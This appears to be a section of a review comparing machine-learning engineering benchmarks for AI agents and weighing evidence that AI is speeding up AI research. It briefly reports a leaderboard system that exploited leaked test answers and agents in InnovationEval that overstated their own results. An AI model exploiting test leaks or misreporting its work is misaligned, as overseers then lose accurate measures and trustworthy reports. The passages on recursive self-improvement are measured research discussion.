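MLOps-Bench also compared scaffolds. GPT-5.5 solved 16.9% of the tasks in a basic agent, about half its score in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only two points higher in Claude Code than in the basic agent. The paper describes the basic agent inconsistently, first as a ReAct-style agent that executes code and later as a "one-shot" wrapper that cannot run tests or repair its work. If the later description is right, much of GPT-5.5's gain in Codex may have come from seeing its own errors.

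BuggyMLE, from November 2026, is closer to ML-Dev-Bench's debugging tasks. Wu and colleagues built 22 small code repositories around Kaggle competitions and had an agent insert faults. They kept a fault only if it crashed the program or clearly lowered the model's score. The agent under test gets the damaged repository and a command line, but no list of the bugs. To pass, it must restore at least 99% of the original score without bypassing the damaged code, and a language model must judge that every bug is fixed. The table gives the percentage of repositories that each model fully repaired.

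| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 4.5% |

One repository is worth 4.5 points, so small differences mean little here too. But on single bugs, the Sonnet line improved from 27.3% with Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, to 90.9% with Sonnet 5.5, released in September. The Wilson intervals, 13% to 48% and 72% to 97%, do not overlap. All models used the same scaffold, so the improvement came from the model. If seven months can make that much difference, the results of a Claude model from October 2024 are a poor guide to how a current agent would handle ML-Dev-Bench's simpler debugging tasks.

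Agents still struggled to repair many bugs at once and to find bugs without symptoms. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a label was off by one position. The score the agent could see stayed at 0.953, while the score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017. All the models they examined fixed silent bugs like this less often than visible ones. ML-Dev-Bench's debugging results show a similar difference between named and unnamed faults, though on very few tasks.

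Padigela and colleagues concluded from their failed runs that agents struggle with large codebases. Wu and colleagues also refine this view. Across eight coding benchmarks, the size and spread of the required change explained 76% of the variance in average scores, while repository size alone explained about 5%. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a one-line repair can be easy even in a huge project once the agent has found the line.

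Neither MLOps-Bench nor BuggyMLE has agents improve a model that already works, so neither shows whether newer agents would pass the six performance tasks.

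## How does it compare with MLE-bench and RE-Bench, and what do they say about automating AI research?

OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench in November. Both focus on raising a score by trying ideas and comparing results, the kind of work at which all five systems failed on ML-Dev-Bench. Both organisations wanted early warning of agents that could do AI research, since companies might then improve their models faster than anyone could study the risks. ML-Dev-Bench has the more practical aim of measuring how well agents can assist developers. Its paper discusses MLE-bench but does not cite RE-Bench.

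### MLE-bench

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped the less carefully vetted community competitions, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They estimated that, excluding training time, an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these and would need more than ten hours for 15.

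The agent gets the competition's description and data, but no code. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to train a model and hand in a file of predictions. It can use a local server to check that the file is valid, but the server doesn't score it, so the agent has to set aside some of its data to estimate the score.

The grader then places the result on the competition's human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, but only the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would be rare even among people, since only nine have ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

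When MLE-bench was released, the best system was AIDE with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. Repeated attempts nearly doubled the medal rate of AIDE with GPT-4o, from 8.7% on a single attempt to 17.0% when the best of six counted. Giving it one long attempt of 100 hours raised the rate only to 11.8%.

Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise where they came from. GPT-4o did about as well on the disguised versions (8.4%) as on the originals (8.5%), though this does not rule out memorisation in later models.

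Scores have risen a lot since then. The highest on the benchmark's leaderboard is 77.8%, from a February 2026 entry by Disarray, a system that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the entry carries a warning that the system used leaked test answers. In several competitions, the data given to the agent reveals the answers. In one, the agent must predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and one column can contain the name of the person who gave the pizza.

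The best result without that warning is 61.3%, reached by two systems using Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, and it is the safer figure to compare with the original 16.9%. But in a few of the competitions, the top leaderboard score is barely better than the median, so a tiny improvement can earn a medal.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, studies fewer problems more closely. Each of its seven environments has an open-ended engineering problem of the kind that arises in AI research. In one, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing its result. In another, it has to write a fast program for a GPU, and in a third, it runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run.

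The score is continuous, with the starting solution set at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1, so an agent gets credit for partial progress and can score above 1. Dong and colleagues later proposed a similar graded score.

METR also had 61 human experts work on the same problems, in 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. These results indicate how hard the tasks are for people, which ML-Dev-Bench does not measure.

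Whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The longer budgets could cover several attempts, of which only the best counted, so 32 hours of human work meant separate eight-hour attempts rather than one person working for four days. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time, which a benchmark with a single time limit would not show.

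METR later reused RE-Bench's environments in its work on the length of tasks that agents can complete. That work counts every run as a pass or a fail, so METR set a passing score for each environment based on what human experts scored in eight hours. In METR's run logs, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a pass rate of about 0.09, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of about 0.97.

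Like ML-Dev-Bench's own scoring, the conversion hides partial progress, so the older model looks worse than it did on the original scale. It also hides how far the newer model exceeds the threshold. At 0.97, this version of RE-Bench is saturated and can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

The older model is the same version of Sonnet that led ML-Dev-Bench. Its successor has a near-perfect pass rate, so current agents would likely pass at least some of the six performance tasks, although nobody has published such a run.

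### The three tests side by side

| | ML-Dev-Bench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 30 tasks written for the benchmark | 75 past Kaggle competitions | 7 environments built by METR |
| What the grader scores | Code, files, saved models or logs; pass or fail | Predictions, against medal thresholds | Results, on a continuous scale |
| Time allowed | 50 steps for two of the scaffolds; no stated time limit | 24 hours | Budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours compared |
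| Human reference | None | Kaggle leaderboards | 71 expert attempts of eight hours |
| Left out | Serving a model; devising new methods | Unclear goals, messy data, existing codebases | Choosing a question; projects lasting weeks |

A medal on MLE-bench does not show that an agent beat people under equal conditions, because Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months and many of them competed years ago with older tools. RE-Bench comes closer to a fair comparison with humans, but its seven environments cover a much narrower range of work.

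The tests also differ in cost. A single pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, while a full run of ML-Dev-Bench cost $17 or less in model fees.

### Why AIDE led one test and tied on the other

On MLE-bench, AIDE was the best scaffold for GPT-4o. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions, against 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, the scaffold from MLAgentBench. But on ML-Dev-Bench, AIDE and the plain ReAct agent each passed five tasks with GPT-4o.

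The detailed MLE-bench results suggest why. AIDE submitted a valid file in 55% of attempts and OpenHands in 52%, so AIDE's advantage came mostly from improving solutions that already worked. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps prompting the model for a better solution until time runs out or it has produced 500 solutions.

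Most ML-Dev-Bench tasks have no score to improve, so they don't reward this persistence. Padigela and colleagues also observed that AIDE succeeded mainly on tasks with step-by-step instructions and immediate feedback.

Jiang and colleagues, who built AIDE, credit its results on MLE-bench to a "competition-targeted design", which fits this explanation. But they overstate the effect when they put AIDE's medal rate at nearly four times that of OpenHands, because they compare AIDE using o1-preview with OpenHands using the weaker GPT-4o. When both agents use the same model, the ratio is about two.

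The contrast between the benchmarks is also less certain than it looks. AIDE was compared with different agents on each, since nobody ran OpenHands with GPT-4o on ML-Dev-Bench. With five passes out of 30, chance could easily hide a twofold difference.

More recent MLE-bench results give better evidence that a scaffold built for the test can raise the score. In October 2025, Famou-Agent won medals in 43.6% of competitions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, a new version reached 59.6% with the same model and the same 24-hour limit. Some of that gain may come from generally better engineering, but a developer who wants help with a faulty data loader can't assume the gain will carry over to that task.

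### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In 2024, when agents were much weaker, Owen interviewed AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI (*Automation of AI R&D*). The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once agents could solve the engineering tests of the time. RE-Bench is now close to solved in its pass/fail form, so that prediction can be checked.

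METR attempted one at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

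This is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

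In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards this as strong evidence that AI may soon improve itself with little human help. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Mowshowitz argues that simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

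METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration just corrects those scores. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

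In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What agents still do badly

A company can speed up its research with agents that could not carry out a project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can carry one out alone. Agents had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

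The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training time, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The agents also overstated their results. Overstatement would help them little on ML-Dev-Bench, where the validation code checks the saved model rather than the agent's account of it, but in research someone has to design such a check first.

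The comparison is demanding, perhaps unfairly. Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, while most research ideas fail, and a team of people with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The early results also cover only one paper.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes a different test with a similar result. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is again a very small sample, but the experiment assesses engineering and research separately within the same project.

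METR found a comparable weakness in models when it ran its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

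A likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, works well when a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction.

Not all the evidence on judgment points the same way. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model under test plans the experiments, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. The measure is

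$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

where each $C$ is the computing power that the expert or the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, against the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. It therefore needed less than half the experts' computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

TasteVal does not contradict InnovationEval, because it gives the model a fixed problem and lets it learn from one experiment before planning the next. Agents seem to be good at this kind of search, but they have done much worse when they had to find a new method or make progress on an open question.

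### Where routine development fits

ML-Dev-Bench tests the groundwork of research, namely whether the data load correctly, the code implements the design and the training run finishes. MLE-bench and RE-Bench test the next stage, in which the goal and the measure of success are already set and the agent has to raise a score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that researchers have to work out the data and the measure themselves. They still expected a model that solved a large fraction of MLE-bench to be capable of many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The RE-Bench results support this expectation if "open-ended" means improving a known score, but InnovationEval suggests that agents that can do this can't necessarily invent a method.

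Automating the groundwork can still speed up research considerably. Suppose that routine work takes up a share $f$ of the time on a project, and that agents make it $k$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 in METR's estimate, it contributes a speedup of about 1.7x. Agents could produce this speedup without contributing any research ideas if routine work used to take at least 42% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since it treats progress as proportional to the number of projects finished and ignores time spent waiting for computing power.

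The same formula shows why the two sides disagree about what comes next. However fast the agents become, the speedup cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$ unless they take over other parts of the work. If routine work takes half the time, the limit is a factor of 2. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* identifies open-ended research as a bottleneck that agents have not overcome. In a companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same team concedes that such research may not be on the critical path. Companies might keep improving their models for some time through better engineering and more experiments on known problems.
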